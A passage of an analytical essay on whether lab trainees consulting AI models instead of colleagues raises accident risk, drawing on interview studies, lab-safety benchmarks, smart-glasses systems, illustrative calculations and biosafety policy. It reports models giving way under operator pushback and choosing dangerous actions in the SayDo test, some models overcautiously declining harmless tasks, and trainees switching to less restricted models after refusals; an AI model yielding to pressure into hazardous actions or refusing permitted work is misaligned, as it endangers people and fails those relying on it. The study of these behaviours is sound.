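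The quote suggests that some of these doctors turned to AI because they had nobody to call. Without AI, they might have phoned someone, waited until the next day or simply gone ahead. The nine could include both doctors who stopped asking their supervisor and doctors who would not have asked anyone, and the study doesn't separate them.

The comparison with the hospital is still useful because one person describes both workplaces and says they would call a colleague in the one where that is easy. If laboratory trainees are similar, a model will replace few questions to colleagues in a group whose older members are always around, but many in a group where they are hard to find. However, this is one trainee's account, and the study excluded doctors then working in hospitals, some of whom may now ask a model before they call a colleague.

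### Why people switch

The most obvious reason for trainees to ask a model instead of a person is that it is available in the evening, after older students have gone home. It also answers immediately. A primate researcher in *Beyond the Desk* sometimes waited a week for his principal investigator to look at hardware he had built, and by then he had forgotten how he built it.

Asking a person also takes some social effort. One computing student in Hou and colleagues' study described having to read people's tone and work out whether they were in a rush, whereas with ChatGPT "you don't have to be polite." Some Anthropic engineers liked being able to ask questions without feeling bad about taking up a colleague's time. Trainee doctors hold back from calling seniors for similar reasons, including fear for their reputation, which asking a chatbot doesn't put at risk.

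People can choose a model for convenience even when they prefer human help. Another computing student found it more comforting to get help from friends, who were suffering through the same assignment, but said that when ChatGPT could solve the problem, he mostly didn't ask them. Trainees in a friendly laboratory may also take some questions to a model because typing is easier, even if they like the older student and trust their advice.

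But using a model can also be embarrassing. Seven of the 17 students mentioned shame or stigma, and some feared that others would think them lazy or stupid. In Anthropic's interviews with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. The stigma might send a few trainees back to their colleagues, but it might also lead trainees to use models privately. A trainee might then tell the older student "I think it's the airflow" without mentioning that the idea came from a model, and surveys would underestimate how many trainees ask models.

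Laboratory etiquette could also lead trainees to ask a model instead of a person. SecureBio's virologist described a rule against asking the principal investigator anything that two minutes of Googling would answer. The rule protected the investigator's time but still left trainees plenty to discuss, because a search engine couldn't diagnose most failed experiments.

The rule covers far more questions once a model can produce a plausible diagnosis in two minutes. A trainee who brings the cloudy cultures to the principal investigator may now look as if they haven't tried, although the same question would have been fine in 2022. The rule might also spread to questions for older students, whom trainees used to ask when they couldn't ask the principal investigator. Something like this has already happened in software. An engineer at Anthropic disliked how common it had become for people to answer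 questions with "have you asked Claude?"

If the etiquette changes in this way, trainees will stop asking people partly because their seniors have taught them to stop. That would be easier to reverse than a change caused only by the model's speed and politeness, because the head of a group can tell trainees that easy questions are welcome.

### The trainee who would have asked nobody

The argument about accidents applies only when trainees have a colleague they could ask instead, and often they don't, because so many people work alone in laboratories. Junior scientists in *Beyond the Desk* struggled with their laboratory's unwritten practices when no mentor was nearby. The primate researcher, who had built equipment out of driftwood in the Republic of Congo, used ChatGPT's voice mode for questions such as which blade to use on acrylic. He described himself as someone who figured things out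 as he went along, so without ChatGPT he might have guessed.

Someone who has no one to ask loses no human help by using a model. Even if the model flags only one unsafe plan in ten, that plan would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Hong and colleagues' trial created this situation artificially, since its novices had no one to ask for technical help.

But people who have nobody to ask also have a harder time spotting a wrong answer. Seven of the doctors Dreher et al. interviewed thought that working without colleagues nearby made AI more useful and also made it more tempting to accept its answers uncritically. Three said a model's answers had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. An isolated trainee might get both more safety warnings and more bad ideas than before.

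Models may also lead people to take on work they would not have attempted alone. Anthropic's employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, and a senior engineer thought the tools made junior engineers bolder about the projects they took on. In a laboratory, a trainee who once needed someone to teach them an unfamiliar technique might now start with only a model's help. This would not replace a question they would have asked a person about a failed experiment, but nobody experienced would have watched them learn the technique.

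### Asking the model first and a colleague second

A trainee can also ask both a model and a person. The psychologist in *Beyond the Desk* nearly had to cancel a day of participants because of a problem with her graphics card. She asked ChatGPT for possible causes, workarounds and checks she could do herself before taking the equipment to a specialist. If the checks hadn't solved the problem, she would have already ruled out the simple explanations by the time she saw the specialist.

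Better questions from trainees who have consulted a model are technically an improvement for everyone. They could help or hurt the incidental check, in which an older student notices a problem the trainee didn't ask about. The trainee may bring better notes and a clearer account of what they did, which gives the older student more to notice. But better questions are often narrower, so the trainee may explain less. Someone who says "my cultures keep going cloudy" has to tell the whole story. If they ask "how do I test the airflow in the cabinet?" instead, they can get a complete answer in one sentence and leave without mentioning the clean bench.

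A trainee who asks the model first may also never ask a colleague if the first suggestion seems to work, even if it is dangerous. For example, a trainee whose cells from the clean bench were uncontaminated would stop asking. Colleagues would then hear mostly about workarounds that failed, although the ones that produced good data are more likely to become habits.

### What seniors lose

Seniors lose information too when trainees stop asking them questions. The older student knows that the next-door bench isn't for cells partly because people have asked about it before. Seniors also learn from these questions which trainees are struggling and need watching, and which equipment is causing trouble.

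They may also get less practice at troubleshooting. Some of Anthropic's engineers worried about losing skills as they handed more work to Claude, including the skills they needed to check its work. One pointed out that when you debug a hard problem yourself, you read a lot that doesn't help you solve it, but you learn how the system works. Another could no longer recall details about tools in conversations with teammates and had to ask AI. A senior scientist who diagnoses fewer failures might likewise get worse at it, which would give trainees another reason to ask the model.

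Hussein (2026), in *Balance human intuition with machine efficiency in scientific research*, worries that young biochemists who press "start" on an automated system don't develop an instinct for when something is wrong. He wants experienced scientists to teach the thinking behind a protocol as well as its steps. His article is an opinion piece and mostly about automation, but scientists seem to share the concern. In the Sapio survey that Buntz describes, 47% worried that AI would reduce learning and career opportunities for entry-level scientists.

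If they are right, the effect on safety would appear slowly. Today's older students learned from people and can still pass on what they were taught. The trainees who learn mainly from models will be the older students in about five years, and some of them may never have heard why the clean bench is off limits.

### What the data can tell apart

Three kinds of trainee would look the same in a survey that only asks about AI use:

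| Before the model | With the model | Questions colleagues hear | Effect on the incidental check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a colleague | Asks only the model | Fewer | Lost |
| Asked a colleague | Asks the model, then the colleague | Similar or slightly fewer | Later, and perhaps narrower |
| Asked nobody | Asks the model | No change | Nothing to lose |

Whether a model makes a laboratory safer can depend on how many of the trainees who ask it would otherwise have asked nobody. Suppose trainees think up 100 unsafe workarounds a year, ask a colleague about 60 and tell nobody about the other 40. If colleagues catch 40% of those they hear about, they stop 24, and 76 go ahead. Now suppose trainees take 50 of the 100 only to a model, which catches 10%. If 40 of those 50 would have gone to nobody, colleagues still hear about 50 and catch 20, the model catches five, and 75 go ahead. If only 20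 would have gone to nobody, colleagues hear about 30 and catch 12, the model catches five, and 83 go ahead. A survey of AI use would give the same result in both cases, because trainees take 50 workarounds to the model either way.

The laboratory surveys can't separate these cases because they cover whether scientists use AI, and sometimes what for, but not whom they would have asked otherwise. In the studies of engineers and computing students, some participants described asking a model questions they used to ask people. The first kind of trainee therefore probably exists, at least in computing, but these studies don't show how common it is. The study of German doctors suggests that the third kind exists, but can't show how common it is either. There are a few good descriptions of the second kind, but no numbers.

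Better data would not be hard to collect. Many research groups have a shared chat channel where people post pictures of failed experiments, and researchers could count those posts before and after the group started using models. The computing students already report that their class channels have gone quiet, which a count could check. Channels don't record conversations at the bench, so trainees could also keep a diary for a few weeks, noting each time they got stuck, whom or what they asked and in which order, and what they would have done without a model, though that last answer would be partly guesswork. A firmer test would be to give some groups access to a good model a few months before others, but most trainees already have one on their phones.

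## Would the model notice an unsafe workaround?

The model would probably notice an unsafe workaround if the trainee mentioned it, but is much less likely to if the trainee leaves it out. In the closest available test, which involved robots, models from late 2026 usually flagged a hazard that nobody had asked about. Nobody appears to have published a test with a hazard hidden in a question about a failed wet-lab experiment.

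The trainee with the cloudy cultures might ask a model for help in three ways:

- They ask whether it is safe to grow human cells on a clean bench. The model only has to know that it isn't.
- They ask what is contaminating the cultures and mention that the next batch will go on the clean bench. The model has to raise the danger while answering a different question.
- They ask what is contaminating the cultures and don't mention the bench. The model has to find out about the plan before it can warn anyone.

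### When the trainee asks about safety

*LabSafety Bench* has 765 multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety, 133 of them with a picture, and 404 written scenarios with open-ended questions. It covers work up to BSL-3 and draws partly on official guidance about biosafety cabinets, so the clean bench falls well within its scope.

Models did well on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 86.55% of the text-only ones correctly, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, answered 84.49%. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 85.85% at predicting what would happen after a particular unsafe act. Whether the clean bench is safe for human cells is roughly this kind of question.

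Scores fell when models had to find the hazards in a scenario themselves. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 67.85%. On average, models covered 70.31% of the most common hazards but only 52.91% of the ways someone might do the work improperly, the category closest to an unsafe workaround.

GPT-4o-mini's lead came partly from writing longer lists. When every model had to name the same number of hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook it. A long list is more likely to include the right warning, but a trainee asking about cloudy cultures may not read far enough to find it.

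The models in *LabSafety Bench* date from early 2025 or before. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones on 164 tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The models answered multiple-choice questions and, in a separate open-ended part, had to list what was unsafe, explain the hazard and plan safe steps. People trained in the field did the same. The last column shows how often each underestimated the danger in moderate- and high-risk scenes.

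| | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score | Danger underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 51.2% | 26.5% |

People scored almost as well without answer options as with them, but these models scored more than 20 points lower when the options were removed. GPT-5.2 found 70.4% of the unsafe factors that experts had marked, compared with 84.8% for people. Only 41.8% of the factors it named were on the experts' list, compared with 89.6% for people. Some of the extra factors may have been real dangers that the experts left out, but a trainee would still have had to pick the important warnings out of many others.

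An older student might not do as well as the people in this comparison, whom Sun and colleagues treat as an upper bound. The pictures also made the task harder than a typed question would have been. A trainee who asked a leading model today whether clean benches are suitable for human cells would very likely learn that they are not, since the rule is in a public handbook. But a trainee who thinks to ask already suspects something is wrong.

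### When the danger is buried in another question

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave models ordinary instructions that were dangerous in context. In one task, someone asks for everything that needs to stay cold to be put in the fridge, but one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for reagents. The instruction never mentions the hazard, but other information given to the model always reveals it, in this case the sample records.

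The test has six laboratory tasks and five kitchen tasks, each in several versions. These range from the simplest, where the model reads a description and writes in chat what an imagined robot should do, to the most realistic, where it controls a simulated robot arm. If the model declines, a scripted operator pushes back up to three times, for example by saying that the culture only needs to stay cold until morning and that the decision is the operator's.

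In chat, the six models chose the dangerous action in 14% of episodes, including those in which they first declined and then gave way. The rate was the same for the laboratory tasks alone. Rates for individual models ranged from 2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 42% for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model. With the simulated arm, the overall rate rose to 47%, almost entirely because of the three open-weight models. The chat result is more relevant to a trainee typing a question.

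The model noticed the hazard in most of the episodes where it failed. In the four versions where the model gives an answer instead of working step by step, 21% of episodes were unsafe, and the model had flagged the hazard in 90% of those. So only about 2% of all episodes in these versions ended in a dangerous action with no warning. If models did as well with troubleshooting questions, most trainees who mentioned the clean bench would at least hear that it was a problem.

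A model that warns a trainee and then backs down is still worse than one that holds firm. If the trainee replies that it's only for one batch and the model then explains how to set up the clean bench, the trainee may reasonably conclude that the danger was minor. Alt found that models gave way about twice as often when controlling robots as in chat, so chat tests don't show the worst case. The safest models also showed signs of overcaution, declining or stopping to ask in some harmless versions of the tasks. If a model warns about harmless plans too often, trainees may stop reading the warnings.

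Troubleshooting may also be harder than this test, for two reasons. A model deciding what a robot should do has to consider the action's consequences, whereas a trainee who asks why the cultures are cloudy wants a cause and mentions the plan to move benches only as background. In the fridge task, the model can also read the name of a dangerous organism in the sample records, but the trainee doesn't mention that the cells might carry something harmful or which way the bench blows its air.

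Sun and colleagues found that safety performance dropped substantially when they removed the explicit safety rules from the prompts given to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A trainee's question about contamination contains no such rules. Newer models may depend less on such reminders, but a test that openly asks about safety could still overestimate how often they would raise safety concerns during troubleshooting.

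A direct test would be fairly easy to build from existing troubleshooting questions. Researchers could add a dangerous next step to some questions and a harmless one to others, ask only for the cause of the failure, and grade any warning separately from the diagnosis. Older students and technicians should answer the same questions, because without their scores researchers couldn't tell whether a model that flagged 80% of the dangerous steps was much better or somewhat worse than the colleague it replaced.

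### When the trainee doesn't mention the plan

In Alt's test, the model always has the information it needs. In a real laboratory, the trainee may see no reason to mention the clean bench, and the model then has nothing to object to.

The model could find out about a workaround by asking, "What are you planning to change for the next batch?" It would often get the same answer as the older student, and the question is useful for the diagnosis too. It is unclear whether models usually ask this, because none of these tests scores them on it. Models could also warn against common workarounds in advance, but the list would be long and mostly irrelevant.

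A photograph might reveal something the trainee didn't write. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models spot hazards in 1,207 computer-generated laboratory pictures. They also gave the models text describing the objects in each picture, their condition and their arrangement. The models did well with the text and much worse with only the picture. The weakest, a small open model called LLaVA-NeXT 7B, scored 0 out of 1 at telling hazardous pictures from safe ones with only the picture, and 0.72 with the description.

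The models had therefore learned many of the rules but had trouble recognizing when a scene broke them. Training a model to describe the scene before judging it nearly doubled its score on the generated pictures. Sun and colleagues also found that models tended to overlook transparent containers and missed small details in low-resolution pictures, and both weaknesses matter for cell culture. A trainee's photograph is also likely to be a close-up of a cloudy flask that doesn't show the cabinet or the room next door.

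A model lacks the older student's knowledge of the room, the local rules and the trainee's habits. Some chat products can recall a user's earlier conversations, but these contain only what the trainee chose to type, not what others in the group have seen the trainee do.

Much of this knowledge is tacit. The New York Times (2026) quotes Jonathan Livny, a scientist at the Broad Institute, as saying that very good experimenters sometimes don't know why they are good. If they can't explain what they do, they can't write it down for a model to read, although they may still notice when a trainee does it wrong.

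A model also has very little power to stop the work. It can tell the trainee not to use the clean bench, but it can't switch the bench off, and the trainee can close the chat window. An older student working two metres away has no formal authority either, but is harder to ignore.

### What a model might do better

A model has some advantages over the older student. It doesn't get tired of questions, so a trainee can ask about the same cloudy cultures ten times in an evening, and each question is another chance for the trainee to mention the plan. It can also draw on safety knowledge from many fields, whereas a cell biologist may know a lot about contamination but very little about compressed gas.

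Investigators found no reply to the Hawaii researcher's question about scaling up. A model could also have explained the danger within seconds. The explanation might not have changed what the group did, but it would have given her something specific to take to the principal investigator.

The most important advantage of a model may be that confessing to it is less embarrassing. A trainee who has been leaving notes on the cabinet's front grille for a month may admit it more readily to a model than to the person who trained them. Nobody seems to have measured whether laboratory trainees are more candid with models, but if they are, they might tell a model about some workarounds they would never mention to a colleague.

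How much a model catches then depends heavily on what trainees tell it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model flags 90% of the dangerous plans described to it and that trainees follow 80% of its warnings. If trainees mention their plan only 20% of the time, the model stops about 14% of dangerous plans. If they mention it 60% of the time, it stops about 43%, slightly more than the 40% assumed for colleagues. A model that flagged every dangerous plan described to it would raise the 14% to only 16%, so once models are good at spotting hazards, getting trainees to describe their plans helps much more than improving the models further.

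### Smart glasses that watch the bench

If a model can see the work on video, the trainee doesn't need to describe it. *LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, from a team at Stanford and Princeton, that uses smart glasses to stream video of what the wearer sees. A model analyses the video every five to ten seconds, compares it with a protocol and displays guidance or a warning in the glasses.

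To train and test the system, the team collected more than 200 videos of laboratory work by seven researchers. Five experts labelled the errors, such as breaches of sterile technique, steps that didn't match the protocol and wrong timing. The general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored only around 2 out of 5 at identifying what had gone wrong. The largest LabOS model, which the team trained on laboratory videos, detected errors with over 90% accuracy in videos it had not seen.

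That accuracy may not carry over to everyday use. The team's *Supplementary Methods and Notes* state that half of the videos contained errors, which is probably far more than in normal work. Suppose a system judges 90% of sessions correctly, with or without errors, and one session in 20 contains an error. In 1,000 sessions, it would flag 45 of the 50 with errors and 95 of the 950 without them. About two out of three alarms would be false, and a wearer might well start to ignore them.

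The published results are almost all about technical errors. In stem cell work, LabOS could flag poor sterile technique and a wrong incubation time, and other demonstrations linked mistakes to failed experiments. Cong and colleagues included safety compliance in the training reward, but they don't separately report how often the system catches a danger to the wearer. Sterile technique can protect people as well as cells, so technical and safety errors overlap somewhat.

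A trainee could work at the clean bench with perfect sterile technique and still be unsafe, and a system that looked only for contamination would find nothing wrong. LabOS might still flag the bench as a departure from the protocol if the protocol specified a biosafety cabinet and the model could tell the two apart. At the cabinet, the glasses would at least have had a view of the notes on the front grille, which did not appear in the trainee's photographs of cloudy flasks.

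Timing also matters. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, raises the questions of whether help arrives before an error spreads and whether the system hands over to an expert when it is unsure. Glasses might detect the clean bench only once the trainee was sitting at it, while a conversation could have revealed the plan an hour earlier. The survey also recommends that developers test glasses under real working conditions, including gloves, blocked views and written procedures that are outdated or contradict each other. Faulty procedures matter because a system that checks work against a protocol is limited by the quality of that protocol.

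LabOS does seem to help beginners get results. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that after junior scientists had trained with it for a week, Le Cong, one of the project's leaders, couldn't tell their results in one procedure from those of experts. This was a pilot in the developers' own laboratories, and Stanford University still lists the technology as a laboratory prototype. Kourosh Darvish, a Toronto researcher who was not involved, told the magazine that the field needs shared standards for validating such systems.

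If the glasses work that well, they might reduce accidents by preventing the failures that lead trainees to improvise. They might also remove more of the people who incidentally catch unsafe workarounds. In an interview with Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, Cong imagined a university laboratory with a principal investigator and trainees, without much of today's hierarchy. Trainees there would have few older students to ask. He also said that people should keep governing risks, and suggested telling an AI system that any action not in the protocol needs human approval. If the same rule applied to the trainee, a person would have to approve the clean bench plan.

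### An assistant that learns the local rules

*Bridging the Experimental Last Mile* (Miura, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) instead drew local knowledge from first-person videos that students recorded while doing powder X-ray diffraction, a common way of identifying crystalline materials. An AI system turned the videos into a manual for that laboratory, including details an ordinary manual might omit, such as physical techniques and sounds that confirm a step has worked. An assistant then answered questions using only this manual.

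When the manual covered a question, instructors found that the assistant's answers matched the guidance they would expect. The assistant declined to answer questions the manual didn't cover. Experts rated its advisory reports 3.25 out of 4 for usefulness and 4 out of 4 for safety.

The safety rating means experts considered the advice safe. It doesn't show that the assistant can spot a student doing something dangerous, because the evaluation tested its answers and reports, not live supervision. The evaluation was also a proof of concept on one technique, with no living cultures. Still, the assistant could explain how people do the technique in that particular room, which a general model can't.

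An assistant restricted to the laboratory's manual may be as useful when it refuses to answer as when it answers. If a trainee asked about the clean bench, it would give either the laboratory's own rule or no answer, and getting no answer is a reason to ask a person. But the restriction doesn't help if the trainee never mentions the bench. Videos can also record bad habits along with good ones, so someone who knows the rules has to check the manual before others rely on it.

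Giving a model more documents is not a reliable fix. When *LabSafety Bench* added retrieved safety texts to the prompts, most models did worse, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The paper suggests that general material, though correct, distracted them from the details of the question. A short manual for one room may avoid this problem, but the two studies used different tasks, so comparing them can't show whether it does.

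Several groups are trying to record laboratory practice in similar ways. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing laboratory practice* describes another system that links written instructions to video and speech from the bench. Scientists in *Beyond the Desk* wanted a monitor for the whole laboratory that could detect an incubator door left open in an empty room and alert someone elsewhere. Such a monitor could also detect a flask of human cells on a clean bench, but their example, like most of LabOS's, was about protecting the experiment rather than the worker.

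### After a refusal

Some trainees will get no advice because the model refuses to discuss their organism. They could go back to a colleague, try a less restricted model or guess. Nobody appears to have followed trainees to see which they do.

Going back to a colleague would restore the incidental check, and trainees are most likely to do this during the day and in a friendly group. But a trainee might hesitate to tell an older student that a chatbot had treated their question as a possible weapons request.

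Trying another model takes less effort, and most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had little difficulty with safeguards. But they were answering test questions, and a trainee with a colleague next door may behave differently.

Safety then depends on the other model. People can run open-weight models on their own computers, outside a company's filters. In Alt's chat tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was about as safe as the OpenAI models, but Qwen3.8-27B chose the dangerous action in 42% of episodes. A trainee who switches models to get an answer about a pathogen may therefore end up with a model that is more willing to help and much less likely to hold firm about a hazard.

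Guessing is the worst outcome, because the researcher shares the plan with neither a person nor a model. It is probably most common late in the evening, when the cultures can't be left until morning and nobody is around to ask.

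## Does the risk of an accident rise overall, and what would lower it?

The overall risk of an accident could rise or fall. A model that catches fewer hazards than a colleague can still leave a laboratory no worse off if enough of its users would otherwise have asked nobody. But if AI also leads people to run more experiments, accidents could rise even with a fairly good model. Nobody has measured the rates needed to tell which will happen. Several practices could keep a person involved in risky changes, though most take senior colleagues' time.

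### How much a model has to catch

A small calculation shows what the answer depends on. Every number in it is invented.

Suppose trainees in a department have 1,000 failed experiments a year, and in 50 of these the trainee is tempted to try an unsafe workaround. The trainee asks a colleague in 60% of the 50 cases (q = 0.6), and the colleague catches the workaround with probability h = 0.6. Colleagues therefore stop 18 of the 30 workarounds they hear about, and 32 of the original 50 go ahead.

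Now the trainees get access to a model. Half of those who used to ask a colleague (s = 0.5) ask only the model, so colleagues hear about the other 15 workarounds and stop 9 of them. Of the 20 trainees who used to ask nobody, 80% (t = 0.8) start asking the model, which adds 16 cases. The model is the only adviser in 31 cases, and it catches the workaround in each with probability m.

Colleagues stop 9 fewer workarounds than before. To make up for that, the model has to stop 9 of its 31, so m must be about 0.29. In symbols, the loss is qsh and the gain is (qs + (1 − q)t)m. Setting them equal gives the break-even point:

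m/h = qs / (qs + (1 − q)t)

Here that is 0.30/0.62, or about 0.48, so the model can be slightly less than half as good as a colleague at catching workarounds without making the department less safe.

| Invented case | Workarounds that go ahead |
|---|---|
| No model | 32 |
| Model catches 20% | 35 |
| Model catches 30% | 32 |
| Model catches 30%, and trainees run 20% more experiments | 38 |

The break-even ratio doesn't depend on how good colleagues are at catching workarounds. If they catch only 40% of the ones they hear about, the model needs to catch about 19% to break even.

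Whether the risk rises depends heavily on how often trainees used to ask a colleague. If 90% of them did, the model would have to catch 51% of hazards to keep the risk from rising. If only 30% did, 13% would be enough. The same model could therefore raise the risk in a friendly, well-supervised group and lower it in a neglected one, and an average across many laboratories might show no change.

The catch rate m also depends on what trainees tell the model and whether they follow its warnings. If the model flags 90% of the plans described to it and trainees follow 80% of its warnings, as in the earlier example, they would have to mention the plan about 40% of the time to break even.

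### More experiments

In the last row of the table, the model catches 29% of workarounds, which would be enough to break even if the number of experiments stayed the same. Because there are 20% more experiments, 38 workarounds go ahead. The model would have to catch about 46% to cancel out that growth.

A university could easily miss this effect. Thirty-eight workarounds in 1,200 failed experiments is about the same rate as 32 in 1,000, so the work would look no more dangerous even though more people were getting hurt. Whether the extra injuries are acceptable depends partly on what the extra research is worth. The same number of senior colleagues would also have more work to check, so they might catch a smaller share of the workarounds.

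There are reasons to expect the number of experiments to grow somewhat. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a 2026 review, notes that remotely accessible and autonomous platforms make experiments easier to run. Active Site's novices were more likely to start each task when they had models, and Anthropic's employees thought they took on work they would otherwise have left undone. None of these sources measures how many more experiments an ordinary wet lab runs because its trainees have a chatbot. Laboratories also have limits that a model doesn't remove, such as money, incubator space and the time cells take to grow.

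Better advice could lower the risk of an accident by reducing the number of failed experiments. Even if the model catches only 20% of workarounds, a drop of about 8% in failed experiments would keep the department's overall risk from rising. That drop seems plausible, since novices who used models in Active Site's trial typically needed one fewer attempt at cell culture. However, trainees who already get good advice from colleagues may gain less than those novices did.

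### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats every workaround as equally harmful, but some are much worse. Suppose 5 of the 50 would do ten times as much harm as the rest, perhaps because they involve a dangerous pathogen, and the model catches 10% of those and 30% of the others. About 32 workarounds would still go ahead, but the expected harm would be about 9% higher than before the model was introduced. A low catch rate for the worst cases is plausible because models are more likely to refuse questions about dangerous organisms, and a trainee may then guess.

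Some trainees will ask both the model and a colleague. If the model catches 20% and everyone who switches to it stops asking people, 35 workarounds go ahead. If a third of those who switch also ask a colleague, the number falls to about 32. This assumes the colleague hears as much as before, which may not be true if the trainee arrives with a narrower question.

Bad advice could also lead to dangerous workarounds that nobody would have thought of alone. If 62% of all failed experiments lead to a conversation with the model, as in the 50 dangerous cases, there would be 620 conversations a year. If 1% of those produced a new dangerous workaround that nobody caught, that would add about six a year, roughly as many as 20% growth would add. A rate that low would be very hard to detect in tests with a few hundred questions.

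An uncaught workaround doesn't necessarily cause an accident either. Most people who grow cells on a clean bench probably won't fall ill, and investigators rarely hear about those who don't. In 2017, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* argued for a national database that would include near misses, which are situations that needed a response but caused no infection or other harm. Many institutions were reluctant to share such information.

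NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research, proposes something similar in its *Request for Comment* (2026), which sets out a draft biosafety policy that would create a national centre for analysing incidents, near misses and anomalies. Institutions could report near misses voluntarily and in confidence. If the reporting form asked whether the person involved had consulted a colleague, a model or nobody beforehand, the centre could start to estimate the numbers invented for this calculation. It still wouldn't learn about most workarounds that colleagues talked people out of.

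### What guidance covers so far

As of October 2026, official biosafety rules barely deal with AI advice at the bench. NIH's draft rules, which are open for comment until 19 October, mention AI only in their definition of novel organisms. Their general duties would still apply when a trainee acts on a model's suggestion. The institution's biosafety committee or its delegate would have to approve in advance any change that could affect the original safety assessment. The principal investigator would have to supervise staff and correct their errors.

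The draft would apply to institutions that receive NIH money, including their research paid for by other funders. Other US laboratories may have different obligations, since US oversight is a mix of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*.

Other countries have similar gaps. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, a 2026 review, looked at biosafety bodies in South Africa, Kenya, Ghana, Uganda and Ethiopia. None explicitly requires anyone to assess the AI models that assist research. The review doesn't present this as a failing, because most of these systems predate the widespread use of AI in biology. According to The Microbiologist, the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance names AI among the risks from new technologies, but as part of its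 advice on laboratory biosecurity.

International standards may not address AI troubleshooting for some time. New guidance on applying ISO 35001, the standard for managing biological risks in laboratories, came out in January 2026, according to ABSA International (2026). It covers topics including hazard identification, training and communication. A revision of the standard is due by November 2028, and its drafters could specify who should approve a change that an AI model suggests.

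In *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026) found "minimal guidance" on AI in research oversight. They accept that models can sometimes troubleshoot better than experienced microbiologists. But they argue that biosafety committees cannot hand risk assessment to AI, because the right precautions depend on the study, the site and the people.

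Hosseini and colleagues also warn that AI could help a novice who lacks the expertise to judge the danger draft an application to modify microbes. This could weaken formal review, just as troubleshooting advice could weaken the incidental check. The committee could once tell from a muddled application that the applicant needed help, but a model can now tidy it up.

Safety staff disagree about how useful AI is for risk assessments. The University of Cambridge's *Why AI can’t write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (2025) describes a department that asked ChatGPT to assess an experiment with hydrochloric acid and got a document for a secondary school laboratory. The department's safety manager, Jessica Fitzgibbon, said that a risk assessment has to be specific and that AI does this poorly.

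The test was rather unfair because the department gave ChatGPT no context. A model that knew about the laboratory would presumably have done better. But a trainee who thinks the clean bench is ordinary seating won't provide the relevant context either.

Some other safety specialists are more enthusiastic. In slides from August 2026, the safety office at Michigan Tech (2026) claims that AI can cut the time needed to compile hazard analyses from 5–10 days to one. In a workshop held the same day, ABSA International set out to teach biosafety professionals to use chatbots to break a procedure into hazards, routes of exposure and protective measures, and to check the results. This advice need not conflict with Cambridge's, because a biosafety professional can recognise what is wrong with a model's draft, while a trainee may not be able to.

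General AI policies for researchers mostly deal with data and honesty:

- Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI Safety, Privacy and Best Practices* (2026) tells staff not to enter personal information.
- Berkeley Lab's *Generative AI Tools in Research* bars confidential data from the tools it covers and makes researchers responsible for how they use the results.
- The UF Dutton Lab (2026), a research group at the University of Florida, expects senior researchers to mentor trainees on appropriate AI use. Anyone with a question about it should consult the principal investigator before going ahead.

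Laboratory managers get somewhat mixed advice. Lab Manager recommends chatbots for finding the causes of obscure technical problems, while another of its articles advises treating AI as an assistive tool, not a decision authority. Training slides from CDC (2024) warn that chatbots can invent facts. The trainee at the clean bench could follow all this advice, check that the diagnosis was right, share no confidential data and still carry out the workaround without telling anyone.

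### Taking every change to a person

A laboratory could require trainees to discuss any departure from an approved procedure with a person, wherever the idea came from, while still letting them use a model for the diagnosis. In the calculation, this rule would lower s for the questions that matter most. It would also cover some trainees who used to ask nobody.

Suppose half of the 31 trainees who rely on the model also tell a colleague what they plan to change. If the model catches 30% of workarounds and colleagues still catch 60%, the number that go ahead drops from 32 to 25. Raising the model's catch rate to 50% instead would have about the same effect.

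Kent State University, for example, already requires the principal investigator's approval for significant deviations from an approved protocol and for work outside the hours of 7 am to 6 pm. If equipment fails or a procedure gives unexpected and potentially hazardous results, a designated person decides whether to continue. The rule about hours would help the trainee whose cultures turn cloudy at eight in the evening, when a model is easier to reach than a colleague.

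There is little evidence of how well such rules work. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories*, which examines the Hawaii explosion, recommends stopping all work after a high-risk near miss until someone has investigated the procedures thoroughly. That rule would have covered the cracking sound the day before the explosion. But a rule depends on the head of the group being willing to follow it. According to the same paper, an inspector had checked 118 laboratories before the accident, and in many cases the principal investigator had not corrected the problems.

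The main weakness of these rules is that trainees have to recognise when a change matters. Kent State's rule covers "significant" deviations, and NIH's draft covers changes that might alter the risk assessment. The University of Edinburgh (2025) requires a formal assessment before any activity on its biomedical campus unless the risk is trivial. To the trainee with the cloudy cultures, moving to another bench looks like an insignificant change with trivial risk.

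A better rule would depend on changes that anyone can see. Trainees could ask a person before they use a different room or piece of equipment, work with a larger volume, or leave out a step. This would cover both the clean bench and the 13-gallon tank in Hawaii, although in Hawaii the person to ask had helped plan the change.

It would also cover many harmless changes, so approval has to be quick. In comments to NIH, ABSA International (2026) proposed light review for low-risk work, including work with well-characterised human cell lines, and NIH's draft allows one person to approve minor amendments. Within a research group, a two-minute conversation with any one of several experienced people might be enough. If trainees have to fill in a form for changes as small as moving a flask, they will stop reporting changes or stop thinking of them as changes.

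### Letting supervisors read the conversations

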